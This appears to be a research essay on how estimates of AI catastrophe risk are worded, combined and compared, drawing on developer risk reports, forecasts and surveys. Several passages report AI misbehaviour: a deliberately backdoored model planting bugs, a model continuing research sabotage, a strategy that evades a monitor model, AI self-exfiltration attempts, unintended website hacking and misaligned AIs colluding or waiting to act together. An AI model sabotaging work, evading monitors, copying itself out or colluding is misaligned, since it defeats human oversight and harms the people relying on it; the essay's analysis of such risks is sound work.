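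Copies of one model are the clearest case of shared risk, because if training gave the model a dangerous goal, every copy has it. Running more copies doesn't make it more likely that training went wrong, but it does put the model in more situations, and some flaws appear only in a few of them. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a model that researchers deliberately trained to put bugs into code only after it had worked several times with the same memory file. The company's alignment audit missed the problem, but its monitoring of models in use caught it.

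Separately trained models may also fail together. In 2020 Hubinger argued that the advanced AIs in use at any one time would probably be very similar. Training costs so much more than running a model that the first developer will make many copies, and most other organizations will find it cheaper to buy access than to train a rival. Some, such as a government that doesn't want to depend on another country's AI, will train their own, but they will probably copy a method that has already worked because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers will also use their first advanced AI to help build the next one, which may then have similar flaws. Hubinger expected groups that were more reckless to build advanced AIs eventually, but thought the leading AIs would be far ahead by then.

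He concluded that advanced AIs would probably all be about equally aligned or all about equally misaligned, so almost everything would depend on the first one. He also thought people would be less likely to get a warning, since misaligned AIs with similar goals could wait and act together.

One commenter objected that similar algorithms don't guarantee similar goals, because companies train the same basic system further (fine-tune it) on different data for different jobs. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning a sufficiently general AI mostly determines which task it does. He didn't expect it to change whether the AI was trying to do what people wanted.

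Some evidence now supports each view. Anthropic writes that alignment is "very sensitive to the details of finetuning", so its findings about one model may not hold for a similar one. In a simulated business with instructions to maximize profit, an early version of Mythos Preview was much more aggressive than two earlier Claude models. It was also more than twice as likely as its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, to continue sabotaging a research project after testers had written the first acts of sabotage into the record. But Anthropic also counts the good record of earlier Claude models as some evidence that Mythos Preview is safe, which makes sense only if models from the same process tend to be alike. The case with a possible shared flaw seems the most realistic of the three, but nobody knows how much of the risk is shared.

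### Later systems, and an event that can happen only once

Using a single p also assumes that every unit is equally dangerous. Later systems could be safer, because developers learn from mistakes and can use earlier AIs to test new ones. They could also be more dangerous, because they can do more and people supervise them less. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but also its riskiest, because its greater abilities outweighed the improvement in its behaviour.

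Suppose Hana thinks the first of ten generations of AI has a 0.1% risk of takeover and that the risk doubles with each generation, reaching 51% for the tenth. Ivo thinks the first has a 5% risk and that it halves each time. Ivo's figure for the first generation is fifty times Hana's, but her total for all ten is 72% and his is under 10%.

Experience with early systems can also change the estimate for later ones. In the example of the flawed training method, if twenty units have run without a takeover, the chance that the method is flawed falls from 10% to about 1.3%, and the risk from the next unit falls to about 0.13%. These lower figures hold only if a flawed system would have acted by then. If it would wait for a better opportunity, twenty units without a takeover are very weak evidence that the method is sound.

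Hana's and Ivo's figures are each conditional on no earlier generation having taken over. A forecaster might instead give the chance that a particular system is the one that takes over, allowing for the possibility that an earlier one does so first. Suppose ten systems arrive in turn, each with a 10% risk if humans are still in control when it arrives. The first has a 10% chance of being the one that takes over, the second 0.9 × 10% = 9%, and the tenth only 3.9%. Since a takeover can happen only once, these chances can be added, giving 65%, the same total as 1 − 0.9¹⁰. Someone who mistakenly combined them as independent risks would get 49%.

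### One failure or one success

The discussion so far has assumed that one failure is enough for disaster, but an estimate can also assume that one success is enough for safety. The Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Doom Calculator* uses both assumptions, with settings that the AI model Grok 4.2 chose. Its result is that building superintelligence is much safer than pausing.

In the calculator's version of a pause, 12 laboratories carry on in secret, each with a 38% chance of causing doom. They share nothing, so all of them have to get alignment right, and the total risk is

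1 − 0.62¹² ≈ 99.7%.

The calculator's version of open development has 24 open laboratories and 6 secret ones, each with an 8% chance of doom. If one open laboratory succeeds, it tells the world how to make superintelligence safe. For this scenario, the calculator gives a total risk of 9.7% from misaligned superintelligence.

The two scenarios differ in the number of laboratories and the risk from each, but the rule for combining those risks matters most. If we keep the 12 laboratories at 38% but one success is enough to prevent disaster, all 12 must fail, and the risk falls to 0.38¹², or about 0.001%. If we take all 30 laboratories from the open scenario at 8% and one failure is enough to cause disaster, the risk is 92%. If the 12 laboratories all succeed or fail together, the risk is 38% under either rule.

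Neither rule is very realistic. Secret laboratories could still use published research and hire one another's staff, so they wouldn't be independent. An open laboratory's success would help only if the others adopted its method in time, which they might not do if it made their AI slower or more expensive. The calculator partly allows for this. Six secret laboratories at 8% each would alone give a total risk of 39%, so a result of 9.7% means an open success usually comes early enough to prevent the harm.

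The case against a pause also depends on how many laboratories would ignore it. The Lifeboat Foundation calls fewer than ten "very unrealistic" but gives no evidence beyond its claim that an enforced pause would drive the work into militaries and countries that don't comply. If only one laboratory carried on, the total risk would be the same 38%.

### Can AI systems restrain one another?

Some people expect well-behaved AIs to keep badly behaved ones in check, much as police forces and armies restrain dangerous people. The engineer Eric Drexler has imagined people using many AI services that together could resist a rogue system. On this view, one misaligned AI isn't enough for a takeover, because it would have to overcome all the others.

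Whether this makes the world safer depends on how similar the AIs are. Suppose there are ten equally powerful AIs, each with a 10% chance of being misaligned:

| What a takeover requires | Risk if the AIs are independent | Risk if they share one fate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one misaligned AI | 65% | 10% |
| At least six misaligned AIs | 0.015% | 10% |

If one misaligned AI can take over alone, similarity lowers the total risk, because ten similar AIs give us fewer separate chances of disaster. But similarity raises the risk nearly 700-fold if a takeover needs a majority, because it removes the aligned AIs that would have resisted. If Hubinger is right about similarity, aligned and misaligned AIs would rarely exist at the same time, so we couldn't expect much help from one against the other.

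Another objection is that the first superintelligence might act before it has any equals. AIs that wait for human approval could also be too slow to stop one that doesn't. Misaligned AIs might cooperate against people, though the commenter who disagreed with Hubinger doubted that their similarity would guarantee this. Humans are very alike and still fight, and even identical AIs could each want resources for themselves.

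Anthropic uses one AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to check much of the work that another, Mythos Preview, does inside the company. The monitor flags suspicious actions, and researchers review the most worrying cases. With its latest settings, it flagged every example in a set of artificial cases of dangerous or scheming behaviour. But an outside tester found a strategy that got past it almost every time. The monitor's misses aren't independent, so a model that knew the strategy might escape notice however often it misbehaved. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview didn't name the monitor's main weaknesses when asked to guess them.

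The monitor and the model it watches are both versions of Claude, so they could also share a flaw. In a few small tests, Anthropic gave a Claude model a reason to overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. Anthropic saw nothing worrying, but says the tests were probably not very realistic.

Even an imperfect monitor can make repeated attempts much less dangerous. Suppose an AI that tries to copy itself to an outside computer has a 1% chance of succeeding each time. If nobody is watching, a hundred independent attempts give it a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But suppose each attempt also has a 20% chance of alerting people, who then stop the AI for good. On any given attempt, the AI is twenty times as likely to be stopped as to succeed, so its chance of ever succeeding is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20) ≈ 4.8%.

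Anthropic makes a similar verbal argument that it would probably detect failed attempts and tighten its security. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that the company would notice. He points out that during one evaluation, Anthropic's AI had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic found out only during a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

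### What a risk report on one model covers

Anthropic published its report on Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and revised it three days later. In the revised version, it rates the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In February, it had rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". Neither rating is a number, so we can't use them in the formula to calculate a total.

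Anthropic's April rating is for the risk that Mythos Preview might misuse its access inside an organization in ways that make serious harm more likely later, rather than for takeover itself. The model might, for example, distort safety research or tamper with the data that will train its successor. The report leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. It also leaves out use by customers, because only a few had access.

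Some of the harm would therefore come through later AIs, which makes it hard to add up the risk estimates for different models. If Mythos Preview sabotaged research and its successor then took over, both models' estimates might include the same takeover.

Anthropic expects to repeat the analysis for new models that could change the result. It also sees "an achievable path to significant improvement" in safety. In the revision, Anthropic clarified that its remarks about future risk concern only failures like those it had found in Mythos Preview, not every way a future model might be misaligned.

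Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) focused on Mythos 5 and an internal system called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It didn't plan to release Model 2, so anyone who counted only released models would miss it. In September, Anthropic also rated the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5.1 as low. The contents of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) indicate that in November the company expressed its alignment assessment of Mythos 5.2 as a change from earlier ones.

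Outside readers have questioned how Anthropic reached some of these ratings. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part about AI automating research in a February report and concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its "very low" rating. In the August report, Anthropic argued that the main kinds of misalignment risk were very low and that it had chosen "low" as the overall rating only out of caution. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had separately rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and a total can't be lower than one of its parts. He also rejected the claim that the report's eight pathways to harm were enough, because ruling out the dangers a company has thought of is weak evidence about the ones it hasn't.

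A developer can also measure its share of the total risk in two ways. Marginal risk is the risk its systems add to that from everyone else's. Absolute risk, as Anthropic uses the term, is the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like that developer's.

Marginal risk can be tiny even when the total risk is large. Suppose the 100 units in the example of the flawed training method are developers. The total risk is about 10%, but if any one developer withdrew, it would fall by only about 3 in 10 million, because the other 99 would almost certainly cause a takeover anyway if the method were flawed. Every developer could therefore truthfully report a marginal risk below one in a million.

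Anthropic avoided this problem in April by saying that "very low" applied to both measures. But its absolute figure assumes that other companies are as careful as Anthropic. The figure doesn't cover the models those companies have actually built, or any that Anthropic or other companies will build later.

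## How far do published estimates disagree once the blanks are filled in?

Published probabilities of disaster from AI run from below 0.01% to above 99%. Some of that spread is real disagreement, and some comes from people answering different questions. To separate the two, we have to fill in the details that most people leave out when they give a number.

### Christiano's 2023 breakdown

Paul Christiano came closer than most. People often asked him how likely a really bad outcome from AI was, and in April 2023 he published a post that answered several versions of the question separately. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reprints his figures:

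| Outcome | Probability | Made up of |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that humans build, 7% by smarter AI that those systems go on to build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% mass death without a takeover, 15% other mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia |

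By "powerful AI" he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete. The figures take into account people doing their best to prevent harm. He asked readers to treat them as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

Someone who wants "Christiano's P(doom)" can therefore choose 20%, 22% or 46%. Six weeks before the post, *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) listed him at 10–20%, and within a week of the post, a newspaper headline put him at 50%. The figures could differ this much even if his views did not change over that period.

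One reader of the post put their number at 80–90% and had thought Christiano's was closer to 20% than 50%. After seeing the 46%, the reader decided the two estimates weren't so far apart. But more than half of the 46% comes from things other than takeover, so the reader also asked whether "AI risk" was still the right name.

Even this careful post had gaps. Readers asked whether "die" meant everyone, and Christiano said he meant more than half of humanity. Another reader noticed that the 11% and the 22% don't show that half of all takeovers kill most people, because the 11% covers only the ten years after powerful AI and the 22% has no time limit. If deadly takeovers after those ten years added another 3 percentage points, the share would be 14/22, or 64%. Christiano replied to a similar question that almost all the takeover risk fell within the ten years, and that his views weren't precise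 enough to draw the distinction. He also admitted treating "most humans die" and "humans go extinct" as nearly the same when he added up the 46%.

The figures also have no calendar dates, and the post doesn't make clear whether they are conditional on powerful AI being built. The phrase "within ten years of building powerful AI" suggests that they are, but the 22% has no such wording. Since he added the 22% to the others, he presumably either assumed throughout that powerful AI would be built or thought this almost certain.

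### Well-known figures side by side

Other estimates leave much more unspecified. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, who keeps a database of such estimates, warned that most "aren't directly comparable". Carlsmith's estimate, for example, covered one type of scenario up to 2070. The philosopher Toby Ord's covered the next hundred years, and Ord thought there was a substantial chance that AGI would come later than that. The commenter still compared the numbers, but told readers to take the result "with oodles of salt".

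Several people appear for the first time in the table below. Yoshua Bengio is a Turing Award winner who helped develop modern neural networks. Vitalik Buterin co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might be misaligned. The "safety leaders" are 59 people who answered a survey before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and work on similar risks.

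| Who and when | Figure | Outcome | Conditions | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, April 2023 | 22% | AI takeover | Prevention included; unclear whether powerful AI is assumed | No dates |
| Bengio, July 2023 | About 20% | "Catastrophic", through AI or people using it | None stated | Ten years for human-level AI; none stated for the catastrophe |
| LeCun, April 2024 | Below 0.01% | AI wiping us out | Not stated | Not stated |
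| Hinton, June 2024 | Above 50%, or 10–20% after weighing other people's views | "Existential threat" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | Not stated | Thirty years |
| Buterin, August 2025 | About 12% | "Doom" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Buterin, August 2025 | At least 9% | Human extinction | Not stated | By 2050 |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Not stated |
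| Safety leaders, February 2026 | 25% (median) | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment | Not stated | Before 2100 |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | About 35% | AI takeover | Not stated | Ten years |

Nobody in the table says whether their estimate is for one AI system or for all of them, but the natural reading is that it is the total risk.

Amodei told Axios there is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly." This estimate is the hardest to use because the phrase could mean extinction, a dictatorship that runs on AI, or mass unemployment with riots, so someone who expects no takeover could still say 25%.

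LeCun's figure comes with the claim that AI doom is less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. That comparison also needs a time horizon, because the chance of such an asteroid strike is tiny over the next year but much larger over the next hundred million years.

Bengio gave some of his inputs, which makes his number easier to check. He put the chance of human-level AI within a decade at 50%, and the chance that AI or humans would then turn the technology against humanity at scale at more than 50%. Those two alone give

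0.5 × 0.5 = 25%,

or more, so his 20% leaves room for at least a one in five chance that such an attack fails or falls short of catastrophe. His figure also includes people using AI as a weapon. We can't extract a probability of takeover from it without knowing how he divided the 50% between humans and machines.

Lists of P(doom)s usually drop these details. They often give Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, as "10–90%", which makes him look almost completely uncertain. In 2022 he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of takeover below 10% or above 90% in a scenario where transformative AI arrives very soon. He was saying how confident other people should be, under a condition that the lists leave out. *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* gives him 50%, though it adds that he was answering "a somewhat related question".

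### Hinton's 10–20%

Hinton has given roughly the same number for years, but for different outcomes and time horizons. In December 2024 he gave it as the chance of extinction within three decades. In 2025, TechSpot reported that he gave it as the chance that AI systems "will take over" and called it "just a wild guess". By October 2026 he was giving it as the chance of extinction in the coming decades, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report of his Guardian interview.

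His expected timing has also changed. A second Chinese article, 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), described his appearance on the BBC's Newsnight the day after Hubinger's post. Hinton said that 10% didn't seem unreasonable, that 1% would be silly, and that nobody knew how to make a proper estimate. He said he used to expect such a disaster in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in 10 or less.

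A 10% risk spread evenly over thirty years is about 0.35% a year, and over ten years it is about 1.05% a year. If Hinton meant his 10% in September 2026 to cover the next decade, as Hubinger's figure did, the yearly risk he had in mind was about three times what the low end of his 2024 figure implies, even though both percentages are 10%.

### Three estimates on one basis

Christiano, Shlegeris and Buterin gave enough detail to roughly convert their estimates to a common basis, the chance that AI causes human extinction by the end of 2050. This chance covers all AI systems combined and allows for whatever people do to prevent extinction.

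Buterin's figure needs the least interpretation. He put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, and we only have to assume that he meant extinction caused by AI. His 12% for doom sets an upper limit because extinction is one form of doom, so his range is 9–12%.

Shlegeris gave 35% for takeover within ten years, so we need the chance that a takeover kills everyone. He says he mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that if AI takes over, about half of the people then alive would die on average, and that there is about a 25% chance that literally everyone does within 300 years. Greenblatt expects most of the deaths in the first few years but says full extinction might take considerably longer. For a low estimate, assume that half of these extinctions come after 2050 and that no takeover happens between 2036 and 2050:

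0.35 × 0.25 × 0.5 ≈ 4%.

For a high one, assume that they all come before 2050 and that the chance of takeover by then rises to 50%:

0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 13%.

Both calculations leave out extinction without a takeover. Shlegeris thinks takeover is the main way AI could kill huge numbers of people in the next decade.

Christiano's 20% is for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI. Assume that it takes powerful AI as given, and that there is a 50–90% chance of powerful AI by 2040, so that the ten years end by 2050. Assume also that everyone dies in 50–70% of the cases in which most people do. (A reader who tried a similar conversion guessed that this share was below 70%.) The result is between

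0.5 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 5% and 0.9 × 0.20 × 0.7 ≈ 13%.

| | Figure people usually quote | Extinction by the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | 46–50% | 5–13% |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | 35% | 4–13% |
| Buterin, 2025 | 12% | 9–12% |

The usual figures differ by a factor of about four, but the converted ranges overlap. Buterin, who looks the least worried of the three, could be the most worried about extinction. Hinton's December 2024 figure of 10–20% over thirty years is also consistent with these ranges, since at a constant yearly risk it converts to about 9–18% by the end of 2050.

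The ranges depend on the added assumptions. For example, someone who gave powerful AI only a 20% chance of arriving by 2040 would get 2–3% from Christiano's figures. Those figures also reflect his views in 2023, and his statements in November 2026 about the next three years were far more alarming.

Two people can also agree about extinction because their other disagreements cancel out. Shlegeris put the chance of takeover within the next ten years at 35%, while Christiano in 2023 gave 22% with no time limit, so Shlegeris was clearly more worried about losing control. But Christiano thought a takeover would be deadlier. By his figures, at least half of takeovers would kill most people, and he added 9 percentage points for mass death without any takeover.

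Buterin's estimates show a similar pattern when compared with those of a commenter who criticized them. The commenter put extinction by 2050 at 10%, almost the same as Buterin, but doom at 60%, five times Buterin's figure. They disagree almost entirely about futures in which people are still alive in 2050 but are doomed or have lost what matters. Those futures account for at most 3 percentage points of Buterin's total and 50 of the commenter's.

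People who are very unsure, and who know what their colleagues have said, may settle on similar numbers without having similar reasons, so the overlap doesn't confirm that the true risk is around 10%. Another researcher, who posted estimates under Christiano's, noticed that many were close to his and guessed that this mostly reflected how uninformative explicit probabilities are in this field. That researcher gave takeover 24% and set aside 33% for futures that fit none of the categories.

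### Disagreement that remains when the question is the same

LeCun's estimate is far below the others whatever period it covers. Even if his 0.01% were the risk per year, which is surely more than he meant, the total by the end of 2050 would be only about 0.3%, roughly a thirtieth of Buterin's minimum.

Surveys give a better test because everyone answers the same question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the estimates ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, which is nearly 400,000 times higher. The question fixed the outcome and the deadline, so they can't explain the gap.

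The safety leaders' survey found much less variation, as one would expect from a meeting of people who had chosen to work on the danger. Still, their answers ran from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Differences over when AGI will arrive explain little of this. Most respondents expected it within a decade, leaving more than sixty years before the 2100 deadline. The correlation between a respondent's AGI date and risk estimate was −0.25, so a straight-line relationship with AGI dates accounts for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

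Some of the remaining disagreement comes from how respondents read the question, which asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" and didn't mention AI. One respondent's estimate came mostly from the knock-on effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapses. Another didn't count disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on the future. A third put extinction below 10% but permanent disempowerment much higher, and said disempowerment might not make the future bad.

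A critic of the survey also objected to calling these people the field's "leaders and key thinkers". He estimated that the circles invited represent perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and said that many had read the same memos beforehand. The organizers accepted that the event drew on a particular community but thought the memos had less influence than he suggested. The 25% median therefore describes one community's opinion, and the spread around it shows that people in the same community who have read the same material and expect AGI at around the same time can still disagree about whether humanity will keep control.

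### Why the numbers can't simply be combined

Averaging the P(doom) estimates of Amodei (25%), Buterin (12%) and Shlegeris (35%) wouldn't give the probability of any single event. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that estimates can't be combined directly if they differ in outcome, period or condition. They distinguish human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose any realistic way to regain influence over the future.

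Even when estimates cover the same period and conditions, their outcomes can overlap. Suppose extinction has a 10% chance, irreversible collapse 10% and permanent disempowerment 20%. The chance of at least one is 40% if no two can happen together, but 20% if extinction and collapse happen only in futures where people are also permanently disempowered. It would be about 35% if the three were independent, but they probably aren't, since an AI that takes control could cause all of them.

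Sienicki and Sienicki also separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that it proves permanent. If C is a civilization-scale catastrophe that AI helps to cause, and E is any of the three permanent outcomes, then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(E without C).

The last term covers the possibility that humans lose control without any disaster, by gradually handing over decisions. An estimate based only on the likelihood of disasters and the share that would be permanent leaves this out.

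They also warn against judging a safety measure by P(E | C) alone. Suppose there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and half of catastrophes are permanent, so the chance of a permanent catastrophe is 10% (ignoring gradual loss of control). A new safety measure then cuts the chance of catastrophe to 10%, mainly by preventing those that humanity would have recovered from, and the chance of a permanent one falls to 8%. P(E | C) has risen from 50% to 80%, so a forecaster who published only that figure each year would seem to report that things had got worse.

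Takeover estimates are also hard to compare because a takeover may not be permanent. Humans might regain control decades later, and a failure to regain it by some date doesn't prove that they never will. Shlegeris's 35% for takeover and the survey's 25% for permanent disempowerment would therefore be estimates of different things even if they had the same deadline. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend comparing how people think a catastrophe would come about before comparing their final probabilities.

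### The defence of a single number

Many people who use P(doom) know all this and think the complaint overdone. Their best argument is that the readings often give nearly the same answer. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2035. She puts the chance of takeover at 20%, and thinks nine-tenths of that risk falls in the first two years after AGI. Her figures would be:

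| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Takeover by 2040 | 18–20% |
| Takeover by 2100 | 18–20% |
| Takeover ever | 20% |
| Takeover ever, if someone builds AGI | 20% |
| Takeover within ten years of AGI | 18–20% |

For her, asking which of these is meant would be pedantic. Only a deadline before about 2037 would make much difference.

Some people hold views like hers. Christiano placed almost all of the takeover risk within ten years of powerful AI, and 73% of the safety leaders gave AGI at least a 50% chance by the end of 2035. When people with such views compare estimates, omitting the time horizon loses little information. It loses far more when one of them talks to someone like the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, who saw more danger after 2100 than before. But people are most likely to argue about their numbers when they don't share these assumptions.

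A fast transition also doesn't settle which outcome an estimate refers to. Christiano's 20% for most people dying and his 46% for an irreversibly damaged future cover the same ten years. Shlegeris calls "What's your P(AI takeover)?" a "totally reasonable" question, but his biggest objection to P(doom) is that the term could refer to takeover, extinction or the loss of everything valuable in the future, which he thinks have quite different probabilities.

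Yudkowsky has suggested asking instead what minimum policy would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. The answer would reveal more about how someone thinks the danger works. But critics replied that this question also leaves details unspecified, such as who would enforce the policy and how low the remaining risk would have to be.

Another defence is that a warning needn't be precise. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's number had no basis in science or research, and that it wasn't scientific just because a scientist had said it. Hinton answered in the Guardian interview that he wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, not to make a prediction. According to 凤凰网, he said that you wouldn't get into a car if someone told you it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

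This is a fair answer to Huang. Nobody would board the car at 5% or 20% either, so the exact figure doesn't matter for that choice. But the example works because listeners assume that the 10% is for the journey they are about to take. If it were the chance that the car rolls over at least once in twenty years of use, many people would still drive it to work. A rough estimate can therefore be useful without being precise, but only if the period and outcome are clear.

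### A format for a complete estimate

One sentence can hold everything a listener needs:

> On *date*, *person* gave *a probability or range* for *outcome, with its threshold*, caused by *one named system or all AI together*, between *start* and *end*, assuming *conditions*, based on *evidence or judgement*.

The time horizon can start or end with an event, such as the arrival of AGI, if the speaker says what would count as its arrival. A speaker whose estimate is not conditional on anything should say so, because otherwise listeners can't tell whether there is no condition or the speaker left one out.

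Here is the format with one of Christiano's estimates filled in. The italics mark what he left unstated:

> In April 2023, Paul Christiano's best guess was a roughly 20% chance that more than half of humanity would die within ten years after the first AI that makes human labour obsolete is built. The estimate covers deaths caused by *all AI together*, whether through an AI takeover or other upheaval that AI brings. It assumes *that someone builds such an AI* and that people do their best to prevent harm.

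## How much does the wording change people's answers and reactions?

A complete estimate helps only if people notice the details in it. A question with a deadline should never get a higher probability than the same question without one. Switching from percentages to odds shouldn't change the answer, because 5% and 1 in 20 are the same number. When researchers ask similar groups of people differently worded questions about AI, the answers often break these rules.

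### Three wordings for AI researchers

Since 2016 the research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. In its 2023 edition, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, got answers from 2,778 of them. They randomly gave each person one of three questions about extinction. All three began "What probability do you put on" and had the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause and the deadline:

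| Cause and deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances", no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median answer for loss of control was twice as high. People like round numbers, so a few changed answers can move a median from 5% to 10%, and the means are a fairer comparison. They differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error, which would rarely happen by chance. The 2022 edition of the survey had the same two medians, with about 150 people answering each question.

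One explanation is that a named cause gives people something to picture. YouGov found a similar pattern when it polled 1,000 American citizens in April 2023. Before any causes had come up, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later in the poll, 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it.

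The researchers may also have read the question about control, "What probability do you put on human inability to control" AI causing extinction, as conditional, asking how likely extinction is if humans can't control AI. A higher answer would be consistent with that reading.

The hundred-year limit made little difference. The mean was 1.8 points lower with it, which could be chance, and the median was the same. The researchers may have expected nearly all the danger to come within a century, or they may have barely noticed the limit. Their forecasts of AI progress don't show which. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. But when Grace and colleagues asked about every *occupation* instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116. Someone could reasonably ignore a hundred-year limit if they believed the first forecast,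 but not if they believed the second.

Grace and colleagues also asked nearly everyone to assume that machines would reach this level, and to divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, including "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This category is at least as broad as extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the question assumes very advanced AI, so the answers should have been higher if anything. The median was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. Respondents also had to consider good and middling outcomes when dividing the 100%, which probably held down the highest answers.

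The format of the question also affected the dates people gave. Some respondents estimated the probability that machines would beat humans at every task by given years, while others estimated the years by which that probability would reach given levels. The probability reached 50% after 34 years in the first group's answers and after 17 years in the second group's. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) estimate that framing effects like this amount to ten to fifteen years. They add that people who share a definition and the same information still disagree substantially.

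AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the newest edition of the survey, with answers from 2024. AI has advanced so much since 2023 that the earlier percentages are a poor guide to what researchers think now. The comparison between wordings doesn't depend on how current the percentages are, because Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random and collected the answers at the same time.

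People who report the results can also change the wording. A headline about a "5% risk of extinction" leaves out disempowerment, which the question also covered. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace warns that it is unclear how much of the probability researchers gave is for literal extinction rather than disempowerment or something else extremely bad, and that the share may be low.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

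The most extreme effect of wording appeared in a follow-up to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute asked college graduates who weren't specialists how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others first saw the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, Grace and colleagues describe a gap of nearly six orders of magnitude (a factor of one million).

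The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we don't know which mattered more. A box for percentages may push answers up by making people think in whole numbers from 0 to 100, which leaves nothing between "impossible" and 1%. The lightning example may push answers down, because someone who has just read "1 in 300,000" for an event that does kill people may feel that the end of humanity must be much less likely.

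The odds answer of 1 in 15 million may not be what people really believe, even though they had more help in thinking about small numbers when they gave it, because it is hard to reconcile with other survey answers. At a constant rate, it would come to about 1 in a million over a thousand years, yet 51% of Americans in YouGov's poll thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within that time. The tournament's superforecasters don't support the lower figure either. Their median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1%, which is a fifth of the public's percentage answer but 150,000 times its odds answer. Most people probably had no number for the end of humanity in mind beforehand and based their answer on cues in the question.

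Does the same problem affect AI researchers? If it does, their 5% could stand for something tiny. Grace and colleagues think there might be a similar effect "at some scale", which their respondents' technical training might reduce. In the FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that it is large:

- Someone who believes 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see how they would reach 5%.
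- Many researchers gave 10%, 50% or more. It would be odd if those people meant what they wrote while the ones who wrote 5% meant almost nothing.
- As far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once.
- People who have thought a lot about the subject should have come across other rare events by now and lowered their estimates, but they give similar or slightly higher numbers.

The first two arguments are good ones against simple rounding. They work less well against the possibility that people have no settled number, because then a different question could move the 50% answers as well as the 5% ones. The last argument is weaker, because people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to spend time thinking about it. Researchers could test this by giving a random half of AI researchers the lightning example and the "1 in X" format.

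### Does a later deadline raise the answer?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suspected that forecasters pay little attention to the time period in a question. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe a test of this in *Superforecasting* (2015). Tetlock's colleague Barbara Mellers asked one group of forecasters how likely the Syrian government of Bashar al-Assad was to fall within three months, and asked a separate group about six months.

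| | Three months | Six months | Six months, if the three-month risk stayed constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 40% | 41% | 64% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |

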